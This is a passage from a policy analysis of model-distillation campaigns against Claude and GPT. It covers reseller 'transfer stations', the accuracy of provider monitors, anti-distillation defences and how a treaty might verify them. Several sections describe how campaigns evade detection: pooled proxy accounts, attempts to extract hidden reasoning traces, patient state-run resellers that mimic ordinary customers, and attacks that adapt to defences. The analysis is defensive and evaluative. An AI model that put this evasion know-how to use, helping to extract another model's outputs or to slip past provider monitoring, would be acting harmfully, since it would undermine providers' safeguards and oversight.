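The main reason to doubt the accusations is that they come from competitors. Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek are free or cheap alternatives to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Anthropic also supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in February it argued that distillation "reinforces the rationale" for those restrictions. It says people wrongly see Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed, when much of that progress comes from American models. It also says that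 extraction at scale requires advanced chips, which is doubtful because the answers are generated on the provider's own chips.

The providers have a motive to exaggerate, but their reports may still be accurate, and some of what Anthropic disclosed is embarrassing to it. It admitted that Claude had analysed surveillance footage for a user with likely army links and that one company had obtained 151 million exchanges in three months. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released the logs behind its claims, which is reasonable because the logs would expose customers' private data and reveal how the companies detect campaigns. Outsiders still have to take the attributions on trust, especially OpenAI's, which came with no evidence.

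### Accounts that providers act against every week

In November OpenAI said it had found several campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The pace had risen sharply over the summer. Even at 5,000 accounts a week, OpenAI would act against 15,000 accounts in three weeks, as many as there were users in the July campaign. It promised details of other recent campaigns, but only a small part of its enforcement is public.

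OpenAI did not say how many of those accounts turned out to be harmless, and Anthropic gives no such figure for the accounts it banned. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how precise the providers' monitors are.

The totals are also a poor guide to how many campaigns the providers miss. Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, 12 times the February total. The companies behind the campaigns may have collected more, Anthropic may have become better at finding the campaigns, or its September figures may include things it hadn't counted before, such as forwarded customer requests. The sources also name different companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, names StepFun, which neither of Anthropic's reports mentions, and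 leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

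## Proxy networks and resold access

Anthropic says the laboratories it accuses generally reached Claude through resellers, whose pooled accounts hide who the customer is. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations. A customer in China points their software at the station's server, pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and gets Claude's replies without needing a foreign bank card.

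In an April 2026 memo, the White House treated these networks as a way for Chinese companies to hide distillation. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, considers that a misreading. Qian says students, professors, programmers and companies all buy from transfer stations because Anthropic won't sell to them directly. If Qian is right, a provider that finds a proxy network still has to work out whether any of the network's many customers is running a distillation campaign.

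### The sellers and their prices

Several kinds of business support a transfer station. Some merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, others provide the foreign phone numbers and payment cards needed to sign up, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale and resell it. According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one operator, the next can use the same suppliers and serve the same customers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* also describes accounts for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and on Telegram.

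Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured part of the market by searching code published with research papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language-model APIs, 21 called at least one unofficial reseller. By tracing those addresses through other code, the team found 17 resellers used in 187 papers, mostly by authors in places such as China where providers restrict access. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed before the team wrote up its results. Resellers are common in research, but these counts don't measure how much traffic they carry.

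The usual price is about 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of 86%, and the $1.3 million of output in the earlier 13-million-exchange example would cost about $190,000. Qian describes several ways a station can sell so cheaply:

- It registers many accounts to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit on each.
- It buys other customers' unused quota, or uses company and student discounts.
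- It divides a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because heavy use under a flat subscription costs far less than the same use billed by the token.
- It uses accounts paid for with stolen cards. Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

Free credit alone can't supply a large campaign. At the prices in the earlier example, $5 buys 50 replies of 5,000 tokens, so 13 million exchanges would use up the free credit on 260,000 accounts. Shared subscriptions are a more plausible source. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

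A station may also sell its logs. Every request and reply passes through its server, and records of programmers solving real problems with Claude make good training data. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from the logs, though Qian could not verify that stations sell them systematically. Anthropic claims that SenseTime bought such transcripts.

### Routers and cloud platforms

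Many customers use intermediaries for legitimate reasons. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that developers use routers to reach many companies' models through one connection, manage access keys, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails. Zhang and colleagues distinguish routers such as OpenRouter, which disclose where they send requests, from the anonymous resellers in their sample.

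A router can still hide a campaign. The three American agencies say some routers automatically obscure information about their users, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. But a registered company with customer records can answer an investigator's questions, which an anonymous transfer station is unlikely to do.

Anthropic describes "hydra cluster" networks whose accounts are spread over its own API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. A cloud company may not share its customers' requests with Anthropic, in which case neither company would see the whole campaign. The agencies add that Chinese companies' software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They recommend that providers, cloud platforms and routers compare their records, but the law on sharing customer data is uncertain.

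| Arrangement | What the provider no longer sees | What it can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer station with pooled accounts | The customer's identity, location and total volume | Text, payment clusters, shared infrastructure, timing |
| Shared subscription | How many people use the account | Usage far above what one subscriber would need |
| Third-party router | The customer's identity and location | Text, and the router's own account |
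| Cloud platform | Often the text and the account records | Whatever the cloud company reports |
| Laboratory forwarding its customers' requests | The person asking and the laboratory's purpose | Text that doesn't fit the account, shared infrastructure |

### Finding the pool and then the campaign

In February, Anthropic reported that one proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed campaign traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If a campaign of 13 million exchanges used all those accounts evenly for 90 days, each would send about seven campaign requests a day, so blocking one would achieve little. Anthropic says a new account replaces each one it bans, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says this happens within hours.

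The agencies suggest looking for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A subscription used at its limit day and night probably serves several people, although a programmer who leaves coding agents running overnight could look the same.

Payment and infrastructure clues can connect the accounts in a pool, but they mostly identify the reseller. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who traced such a pool to its operator would still need to find out which customer sent each request.

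High volume doesn't prove distillation either. In April 2026, a Chinese company running fake dating apps used reseller accounts to send Claude about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, according to Anthropic's September review of misuse. That is nearly 170,000 a day, more than the 13-million-exchange campaign would average if spread over 90 days. The messages came from software repeating similar instructions, but the company was not distilling Claude.

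The text of requests should be more useful for detecting a campaign if the provider identifies the pool first. Suppose that a provider answers 60 million requests a day and a campaign sends 144,000 of them, or 0.24%. If the campaign sends them all through a pool of 20,000 accounts that makes a million requests a day, it accounts for 14% of the pool's traffic. Liu and colleagues' test caught 94% of cases at a 10% share. The provider would have to compare the pool with other resellers' pools rather than with its overall traffic, because transfer-station customers probably ask for more programming help than the average customer and would look unusual even without a campaign.

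This only works when the campaign's questions differ from those of the other customers.

### When real users write the questions

In an ordinary distillation campaign, the operator chooses the questions, which leaves a pattern. The questions may concentrate on one skill, follow a template or come from a public list. When a laboratory forwards its own customers' requests, thousands of people choose the questions for their own reasons.

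The almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot relayed would have looked ordinary to a monitor that read only their text. If they covered the same mix of subjects as requests from Claude's own customers, the monitor would have had nothing to detect, however long it collected evidence.

DeepSeek's preference for customers with coding tools probably made its relayed requests even harder to distinguish from those of Claude's paying customers, because the ones sent from Claude Code were already in the same format.

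Users sometimes expose a relay by sending data that doesn't match the account, but a request to fix a bug in a web page usually contains no such clue. The provider can also look for accounts that take turns sending requests or share infrastructure, but those patterns don't show whether the operator is saving the replies to train a model.

Xiaomi's replays of saved conversations may be easier to recognise. A replayed conversation can include earlier replies that another model wrote, and many replays may arrive in a batch long after the customers have finished. But customers of routers also switch models partway through a conversation, so a provider could not treat every request containing another model's replies as a replay.

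Buying a reseller's logs leaves even less evidence. Customers send requests to Claude for their own purposes, and the reseller keeps a copy of each exchange. Because no request was made to train a model, even a perfect analysis of the traffic would not reveal a distillation campaign. The same is true when a laboratory owns the reseller. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up its shell company to harvest exchanges, because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. That inference is reasonable but circumstantial, since resellers' customers mostly want Claude and GPT models anyway.

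### Whether the buyer gets the right teacher

A laboratory that buys access from a reseller may receive answers from a weaker model than the one it paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and reseller, covering three of the 17 resellers in their study. They asked each endpoint questions that different models tend to answer differently, then compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed to match the advertised model. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, most resembled a small open-weight model from Zhipu. In tests on models of known identity, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain all eleven failures.

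These tests took place between September and December 2025. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual and reasoning questions, and compared the replies with those from the official APIs. The replies differed significantly at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the other ten. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly.

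The difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and how much accuracy it lost. Changed settings or added instructions could also lower accuracy even if the model is the same. Wu and colleagues included only resellers with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States, so their results may not apply to the Chinese transfer stations that serve distillation campaigns.

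For identical requests, five of the resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether these resellers had added hidden text or only inflated the count. If they add text, the provider may receive the same long passage from every account in the pool and could use it to link the accounts, much as it could with the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests.

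Buyers can cheaply check which model they are getting. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Different models favour different options, so the pattern of choices helps identify the model. Each check takes 250 requests, which cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents on the four models they priced. But a reseller that recognises the test can send it to the real model and use a substitute for other requests. Partial substitution is also hard to detect when the two models are closely related. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna was flagged only 4% of the time.

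A serious campaign would probably notice eventually if a reseller substituted another model, because the student model would stop improving. Even so, substitution makes resellers' records unreliable evidence. In a transfer station's logs, each answer would be labelled with the model the customer ordered, so an inspector would need the provider's logs to establish which answers came from the provider's model.

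### What a state could add

The companies accused of distillation so far had to watch their costs, and mostly used networks that also served other people. A government could run its own resellers in several countries and sell access at a loss. The low price would attract honest customers, who would supply realistic questions, and their traffic would hide any questions the government added. A government could also order companies on its territory to hand over saved conversations. In that case, the provider would see only the original customers' requests, and the companies might not know why the government wanted the data.

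State institutions already use ordinary resellers. In one reseller's account, Anthropic found a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour on the application. Anthropic could link it to the laboratory because the text described the laboratory's facilities and plans, but a list of mathematics problems would not identify its sender in this way.

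A state trying to keep a treaty violation secret would take risks by using commercial resellers. The operators can read and store everything sent through them, they may sell it, and their account pools may already be under investigation because of other customers. A state-run reseller would avoid most of these risks but would need accounts that pass the provider's identity checks.

Just Security proposes sanctions on proxy service operators as well as on the laboratories. Sanctions could work against a large, established operator, but anonymous individuals ran most of the resellers in Zhang and colleagues' sample, and they would be hard to name as targets. Just Security also notes that Chinese technology companies under American restrictions have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

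A treaty could instead require each member to close unauthorised resellers on its own territory. According to Qian, Chinese rules already forbid AI services that have not registered and passed a security assessment, but most transfer stations operate without punishment. The stations take payment through Chinese apps and advertise in public, so the Chinese government could act against them more easily than Anthropic can from abroad. But this requirement would do little to stop a reseller run by the government itself or based in a country outside the treaty.

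## How often monitoring would catch a campaign

Only one provider has published results on how well its defences against distillation work in live service. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest from Claude. The company measured this itself, and no outsider has checked it. The figure also measures the amount of data harvested, whereas a treaty body would want to know the share of campaigns detected.

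### Anthropic's October results

Anthropic's new defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company now controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and punishes persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, and that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

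Some of those bans came less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. This is the most useful detail for a treaty because it concerns detecting a campaign, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how typical that speed is.

The amount of data harvested can fall without any improvement in detection. If Claude refuses to read a trace that came from another account, the extraction fails whether or not Anthropic knows who tried it. Distillers may also have switched to collecting ordinary answers, which would lower the count of reasoning tokens without stopping the campaigns. Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognises, so data taken with a new technique it missed would not appear in the total. Clubic reports that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how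 long the defences will hold against new techniques.

Even if monitoring cut the data a campaign collected by 90 to 99%, the rest could be useful. A campaign that would have collected 6.4 billion reasoning tokens, the estimated size of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, would still get 64 to 640 million, compared with 4.7 million in the final *s1* training set.

The 0.1% figure presumably applies to requests, since the classifier screens requests. At that rate, a provider that answers 60 million requests a day would block 60,000 harmless ones. If errors fell at random, a customer who sent 1,000 harmless requests a day would have a 63% chance of at least one block each day. A blocked request is therefore poor evidence against an account, and the false alarm rate per account could be much higher than 0.1%. Honest customers also pay for some of these errors, because Anthropic has charged for certain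 blocked requests since 24 September, even when Claude gives no answer.

In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones, the company says. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, says the results pool six attacking models, and that the attackers could adapt their methods but had no inside access to the model. It also says the new models tie each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it, so the API discards later reasoning if someone edits an earlier message.

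A lower success rate should also help detection, because an attacker has to make more attempts and few ordinary users make any. At 0.2%, collecting 1,000 traces would take about 500,000 attempts. But 0.2% is an average over many methods, and an attacker who found a reliable one would need far fewer attempts. The unnamed laboratory that sent Claude 12,000 test requests was looking for the few methods that worked.

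Outside assessments are rare and less precise. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee in April that the leading American companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success", and that they must weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

### Altering the answers

A provider that misses a campaign might still limit what the student learns by changing the answers it sends to everyone. In *DistillGuard*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 10,000 answers, Jiang tested nine configurations of such defences. Three paraphrased the teacher's answers at increasing strength, three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, two cut long answers short, and one removed the reasoning. Jiang tested each student on mathematics, programming and open-ended conversation.

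Only one of the 27 combinations of defence and test showed a substantial effect. Mathematics scores fell when the reasoning was missing. The table gives the strongest version of each defence. Its last column gives the teacher's own score after the defence has altered its answers, which measures the harm to honest customers.

| Defence | Student, maths (%) | Student, code (%) | Teacher, maths (%) |
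|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Full paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Wrong answers mostly damaged the student's conversation, where its score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Removing the reasoning worked but nearly destroyed the product. (The teacher in this test did its working in the visible answer. A provider whose model reasons separately can hide the reasoning and still give a correct answer, so real customers would lose much less.)

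Jiang's results are weaker evidence against these defences than they look. Judging by Guha and colleagues' score for the same model without distillation, training on even the unaltered answers did not improve the student's mathematics. If so, there was no gain for a defence to remove, and the scores would barely change however well it worked. Jiang's results table does not include the untrained student, so the programming results may have the same problem. The study also used a teacher and student from the same family of models, and an attacker who trained on every answer as received.

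Attackers can weaken defences against distillation by adapting to them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) finds that researchers have tested these defences only against a narrow range of attackers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), existing defences were significantly less effective against a student that gives more weight to the answers it expects to learn most from. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), however, offers some evidence that a defence can survive rewriting. It changed the style of the teacher's reasoning, and students trained on that reasoning still did worse at school mathematics even though the attacker had first paraphrased it with DIPPER, a program from 2023. A state would have much stronger programs for rewriting text.

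Providers already use some of these methods. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic inserts made-up tool definitions into some sessions and summarises the model's reasoning between tool calls. Hiding the reasoning has the strongest evidence of these defences, but in Jiang's results it did nothing to protect programming skill. To protect ordinary answers, a provider would have to rely on detecting the campaign.

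### How many flags would be right

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 500 of which belong to campaigns. Its monitor detects 90% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which is far better than any published method has managed at that scale. It would flag 450 campaign accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 31% of its flags would be correct.

The same monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right, would depend heavily on the number of campaign accounts. It would be 82% with 5,000 accounts, as in one of Alibaba's pools, but 4% with 50, as in Khilar's simulations. Precision measured during a summer of very large campaigns would therefore be a poor guide to how the monitor would perform against a small, careful one.

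Staff can improve on this by checking each flag against other records, such as payments and network addresses. If the check confirmed 95% of the campaign accounts and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless ones, about 428 correct flags and 20 false ones would remain, so 96% would be correct. Staff would have to investigate all 1,450 flags. The estimate assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. Both might wrongly flag a company that runs a benchmark from several accounts, since its queries would cover one subject and its accounts would share a credit card.

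A provider can catch a campaign without catching most of its accounts. If all 500 accounts belonged to one operator and the monitor had a 1% chance of flagging each, the probability of flagging at least one would be over 99%. On average it would flag five, and staff would have to spot the connection between those five among the thousand harmless accounts. Khilar's methods for using known accounts to find others started with 20% or 30% of the campaign, whereas these five would be only 1%.

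### Campaigns that nobody counted

Nobody knows what share of distillation campaigns providers catch, because nobody knows how many take place. Providers' reports list only the campaigns they found, so a provider that caught 14 out of 15 would publish much the same report as one that caught 14 out of 100.

Ecologists face this problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. Two providers could do the same with their lists of campaigns. Say that provider A catches 10 campaigns, provider B catches 8, and 4 appear on both lists. A caught 4 of B's 8, so A seems to catch about half of all campaigns. Its own 10 should then be about half of the total:

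N ≈ (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Together the providers detected 14 campaigns (10 + 8 − 4), or 70% of the estimated 20. The numbers are invented, and the estimate is rough because the lists are so short. An overlap of three would have raised the estimate to 27, and an overlap of five would have lowered it to 16.

The method assumes that B is no more likely to catch a campaign if A has caught it. Providers break this assumption when they share information. Anthropic and OpenAI both share technical indicators with other providers, and partners helped Anthropic attribute some of the February campaigns. Suppose A tells B about two campaigns B had missed. B's list grows to 10 and the overlap to 6, so the estimated total falls to about 17. The providers then appear to have caught 84% of campaigns, though they have found nothing new. If they share everything, both lists contain the same 14 campaigns, the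 estimate is 14, and detection appears to be perfect.

Sharing findings is still the right policy because it catches more campaigns, but it spoils the only record anyone could use to estimate how many go undetected. The published lists already have this problem. Anthropic accused seven companies in September, and the three American agencies named six, five of which were the same. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 8.4 companies, and the two lists together name eight. But the formula assumes the lists are independent, and the agencies surely knew what Anthropic had found, so the result isn't good evidence that almost nobody has escaped.

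Even providers that shared no information would tend to miss the same campaigns. If two providers each had an 80% chance of catching each of 10 careless campaigns and a 10% chance of catching each of 10 patient ones, each would catch nine on average, with 6.5 in common. The estimate would then be 12.5 campaigns instead of 20, and most of the missing ones would be patient. The estimate can also be too high, because a campaign that used only Claude could never appear on OpenAI's list, which shrinks the overlap.

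A treaty could fix part of this problem with little effort. Each provider would send the treaty body a sealed, dated list of its own findings before sharing any of them with other providers. Comparing these lists would remove the effect of tip-offs, but patient campaigns would still be undercounted.

### The standard nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, can set a detection rate without knowing how many states cheat because it starts from a defined violation. A "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb would take, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's traditional goals are a 90 to 95% probability of detecting the loss of that much and a false alarm probability of no more than 5%. It also sets time limits for detection,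 such as one month for plutonium that is ready for use.

Inspectors can then work out how much checking they need. Suppose that a store holds 200 sealed containers and a state would have to empty 10 of them to obtain a significant quantity. To have a 90% chance of opening at least one empty container, the inspectors must check

n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 41

containers chosen at random. The calculation works because the state has declared its stock and can't predict which containers they will pick. Providers have no declared stock of campaigns, and a campaign can be designed to resemble ordinary customers.

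Even the IAEA cannot meet its goals in some places. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% standard error in measurement is 80 kg. To be detected 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, a loss must be about 3.3 standard errors, or some 260 kg. That is more than 30 significant quantities, so the agency also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors' visits at such plants.

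The false alarm figures aren't directly comparable. The 5% figure is the chance of a false alarm in one test of one material account, so a hundred such tests would produce about five. At the same rate, testing a million customer accounts would produce 50,000. The closest equivalent in the distillation research is Khilar's weekly false alarm rate for a whole population of users, which stayed below 2% for the best detector.

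A distillation treaty would have trouble setting its own significant quantity, because a thousand well-chosen answers can bring out one narrow skill in a capable student model, while a broad range of skills takes millions. A limit in the millions would be easier to monitor but would allow a violator to copy a narrow skill. The time limit for detection would also have to be short, since the student in the earlier example trained for two days on 16 chips.

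Providers could still copy the IAEA's approach of testing against a defined violation. A treaty body could hire a team to run campaigns of an agreed size against a provider without telling its monitoring staff, and count how many the staff caught. If the team ran 20 campaigns and the staff caught them all, the true detection rate for campaigns of that kind would very probably be above 86%, because a lower rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The test wouldn't require knowing how many real campaigns there are, though the result would apply only to the kinds of campaign the testers thought of.

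### Estimates for three kinds of campaign

Nobody has run such a test, so any figure for real campaigns is a judgement. The ranges below are rough estimates of the chance that at least one provider recognises a campaign as a coordinated effort to collect outputs within three months. They don't cover whether the provider could identify the state responsible.

| Campaign | Chance of being noticed |
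|---|---|
| Careless | 80–95% |
| Proxied | 30–70% |
| Patient and state-run | 0–15% |

A careless campaign sends millions of requests from accounts that share payment methods, repeats the same prompts, or tries to extract hidden reasoning. Khilar's best detector caught every plain campaign in the later weeks from text alone, though those campaigns made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts. Real providers also have payment and network records, which exposed most of the campaigns reported in 2026. Those reports can't establish the lower end of the range because they include only campaigns that were caught. The upper end is below 100% partly because a cloud platform may hold the records the provider needs.

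For a proxied campaign, the provider has to find the reseller's pool and then recognise the campaign inside it. Several providers found pools in 2026, so 60 to 90% seems fair for the first step. For the second, Liu and colleagues report detection rates of 59 to 94% for campaigns with 5 to 10% of the traffic, but they used fixed datasets, so 50 to 80% is plausible in live service. Together, these give a detection rate of about 30 to 70%. This estimate applies to campaigns whose operators write the questions. When a laboratory forwards its own customers' requests, the second step mostly depends on a customer revealing something that doesn't fit the account.

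A patient state campaign would run its own resellers, spread ordinary-looking questions over many accounts and avoid trying to extract hidden reasoning. Khilar's detectors caught the hardest test campaign in no more than 4% of weeks, even though that campaign had an unrealistically large share of the accounts. The upper end of 15% is close to a guess, and allows for discovery outside query monitoring through a defector, a reused credit card or an engineer who pastes training code into the teacher model. If the state took only conversations that companies on its territory had already saved, query monitoring could not detect it.

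Only careless campaigns would face a detection probability near the IAEA's 90%. A state that wanted several skills might run several campaigns, which would help the monitors somewhat. If each of five campaigns had an independent 10% chance of being caught, the monitors would have a 41% chance of catching at least one. The real chance would probably be lower, because the same agency would run all five and a method that hid one would tend to hide the others.

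## Separating state programmes from ordinary synthetic-data customers

A provider that recognises a coordinated effort to collect its model's outputs must still establish whether the collector means to train a rival model and whether a government is directing the work. Until it has established both, no one could treat the effort as a state's treaty violation. Different people hold the evidence of the collection, its purpose and any government direction.

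| Question | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection: is someone gathering outputs in bulk? | Volume, timing, repeated prompts, linked accounts | The provider, cloud platforms, resellers |
| Purpose: will the outputs train a rival model? | Training code, stored datasets, staff messages, published papers | Mostly the collector |
| Direction: is a government behind it? | Orders, contracts, budgets, who receives the finished model | The government and the collector, perhaps foreign intelligence services |

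A provider learns the purpose of collection mainly when collectors reveal it, as SenseTime did by having Claude launch and monitor its training runs. The provider's logs will hardly ever contain a government order, and requests that serve a state's interests are weaker evidence of state direction than they appear. For example, DeepSeek requested censorship-safe answers, but Chinese rules require AI services to pass a security assessment, so any Chinese company has a reason to want a model that avoids censored subjects, whether or not an official told it to distil Claude.

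Doubt also builds up from one question to the next. Suppose a provider is 95% sure that a group of accounts is collecting in bulk, that 60% of such groups are training a rival model, and that governments direct one in 20 of those. The chance that the provider has found a state programme is then

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.05 ≈ 2.9%.

The figures are invented, but better query monitoring could raise only the first of them.

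### Customers who collect in bulk lawfully

Synthetic data is training data written by a model, and many customers buy it for ordinary reasons. An insurer with 200,000 old claim letters, for example, might ask a strong model to sort each letter into one of 30 categories, then train a small model on the results to sort future letters cheaply on its own computers. This is distillation by any definition. If the insurer finishes in ten days, it sends 20,000 requests a day, all with the same template. That is more than twice the daily rate needed to collect the 800,000 outputs used to train DeepSeek's student models in 90 days. The insurer differs from a campaign only in its purpose, which is to sort letters and not to build a rival to Claude.

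Academic dataset builders are harder to classify because some of them do train general reasoning models. *OpenThoughts* and *s1* both describe the work in enough detail to establish its purpose, but a provider could not have determined that from its logs before the papers came out. Some researchers use resellers, so even bulk collection through a proxy network can be academic work.

Companies that test models send the same difficult questions a distiller would, often several times each to average out random variation. They return whenever a new model appears, much as MiniMax did. Some spread the work over several accounts, one per department or project, and switch accounts when one reaches its limit.

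Customers who use a provider's own distillation tools are the easiest to rule out, because they have told the provider what they are doing and the student model usually stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can check how capable it is.

### Benchmark runs that set off the monitor

Khilar measured how often a query monitor mistakes ordinary synthetic-data customers for distillers. Harmless groups ran the school maths benchmark GSM8K from 3 or 10 accounts. The original version of the monitor raised an alarm on them in 79–80% of weeks, and it caught distillation campaigns in 79%.

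The alarm does not help distinguish distillation from a maths benchmark. If ten groups of customers run a benchmark for every group that is distilling, benchmarks will cause about 91% of the alarms from these groups.

Khilar repeated the test on the 17 later weeks, with all three detectors.

| Detector | Distillation campaign, 50 accounts | Benchmark, 10 accounts | Benchmark, 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
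| Original table | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed table | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Hollowed table, up to 20 groups | 97% | 97% | 93% |

The hollowed table does better with three accounts because it uses only the links between pairs of accounts. Three accounts make 3 pairs, ten make 45 and fifty make 1,225. But a company that tests models from ten accounts gets no benefit from this.

Broader benchmarks cause fewer false alarms. When harmless groups ran MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, the original monitor raised an alarm in only 2–7% of weeks. It similarly missed campaigns without a narrow subject.

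Khilar also tried using a classifier to tell whether questions came from a dataset or a person. It caught no campaigns at a 1% false alarm rate, because every week the accounts whose questions looked most like a dataset were harmless.

A small simulation that varied the provider's own answers had the same problem. Each answer ended with one of four equivalent suggestions for a follow-up question, chosen at random. If one account received a suggestion and another account then asked that question, the two were probably sharing answers. When a campaign took 10% of its later questions from these suggestions, the method detected it within four weeks 62% of the time. It also flagged a harmless team that shared answers 62% of the time.

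A provider could check whether the questions match a published test set, which would clear some benchmark runs of suspicion. It could also ask the customer. But according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies instead advise providers to vary the answers they give suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning, or send the suspect to a weaker model without saying so.

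Weakening answers secretly makes sense against a real distiller, who would otherwise switch accounts. But if the suspicion is wrong, a tester may publish a false score, or a researcher may release a dataset of weakened answers, and neither will know to complain. The agencies say that providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but a provider has to recognise them first. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that behavioural rules can get this judgement wrong in both directions. A treaty body would also lose evidence of purpose that only the customer has, because a customer who doesn't know about the suspicion can't supply it.

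### Breaking a contract and breaking a treaty

OpenAI's terms of service have long barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, while Anthropic's exclude Chinese companies altogether.

Breaking the regional rule is not evidence of distillation. A student in Shanghai who uses Claude through a transfer station to fix a web page breaks it with the first request. The rule against competing models relates more closely to a customer's purpose, but it protects a company's business, and American companies can break it too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Nobody has suggested that a foreign government was involved.

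A treaty binds states, which have signed no contract with OpenAI. If a breach of contract counted as a treaty breach, a company could change a foreign government's obligations by editing its website, and no government would accept that. China already objects to a weaker link between company terms and government accusations. Its Commerce Ministry complained in September that American companies' user agreements contain broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms, and that the US appeared to endorse those terms in its accusations, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

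The MIRI draft has no article on distillation, so a state could order its laboratories to distil Claude through thousands of false accounts, each in breach of contract, without violating the treaty if the training run was small enough. An article that closed this gap would need careful wording to avoid covering the insurer.

### What the joint advisory claims

In an advisory published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

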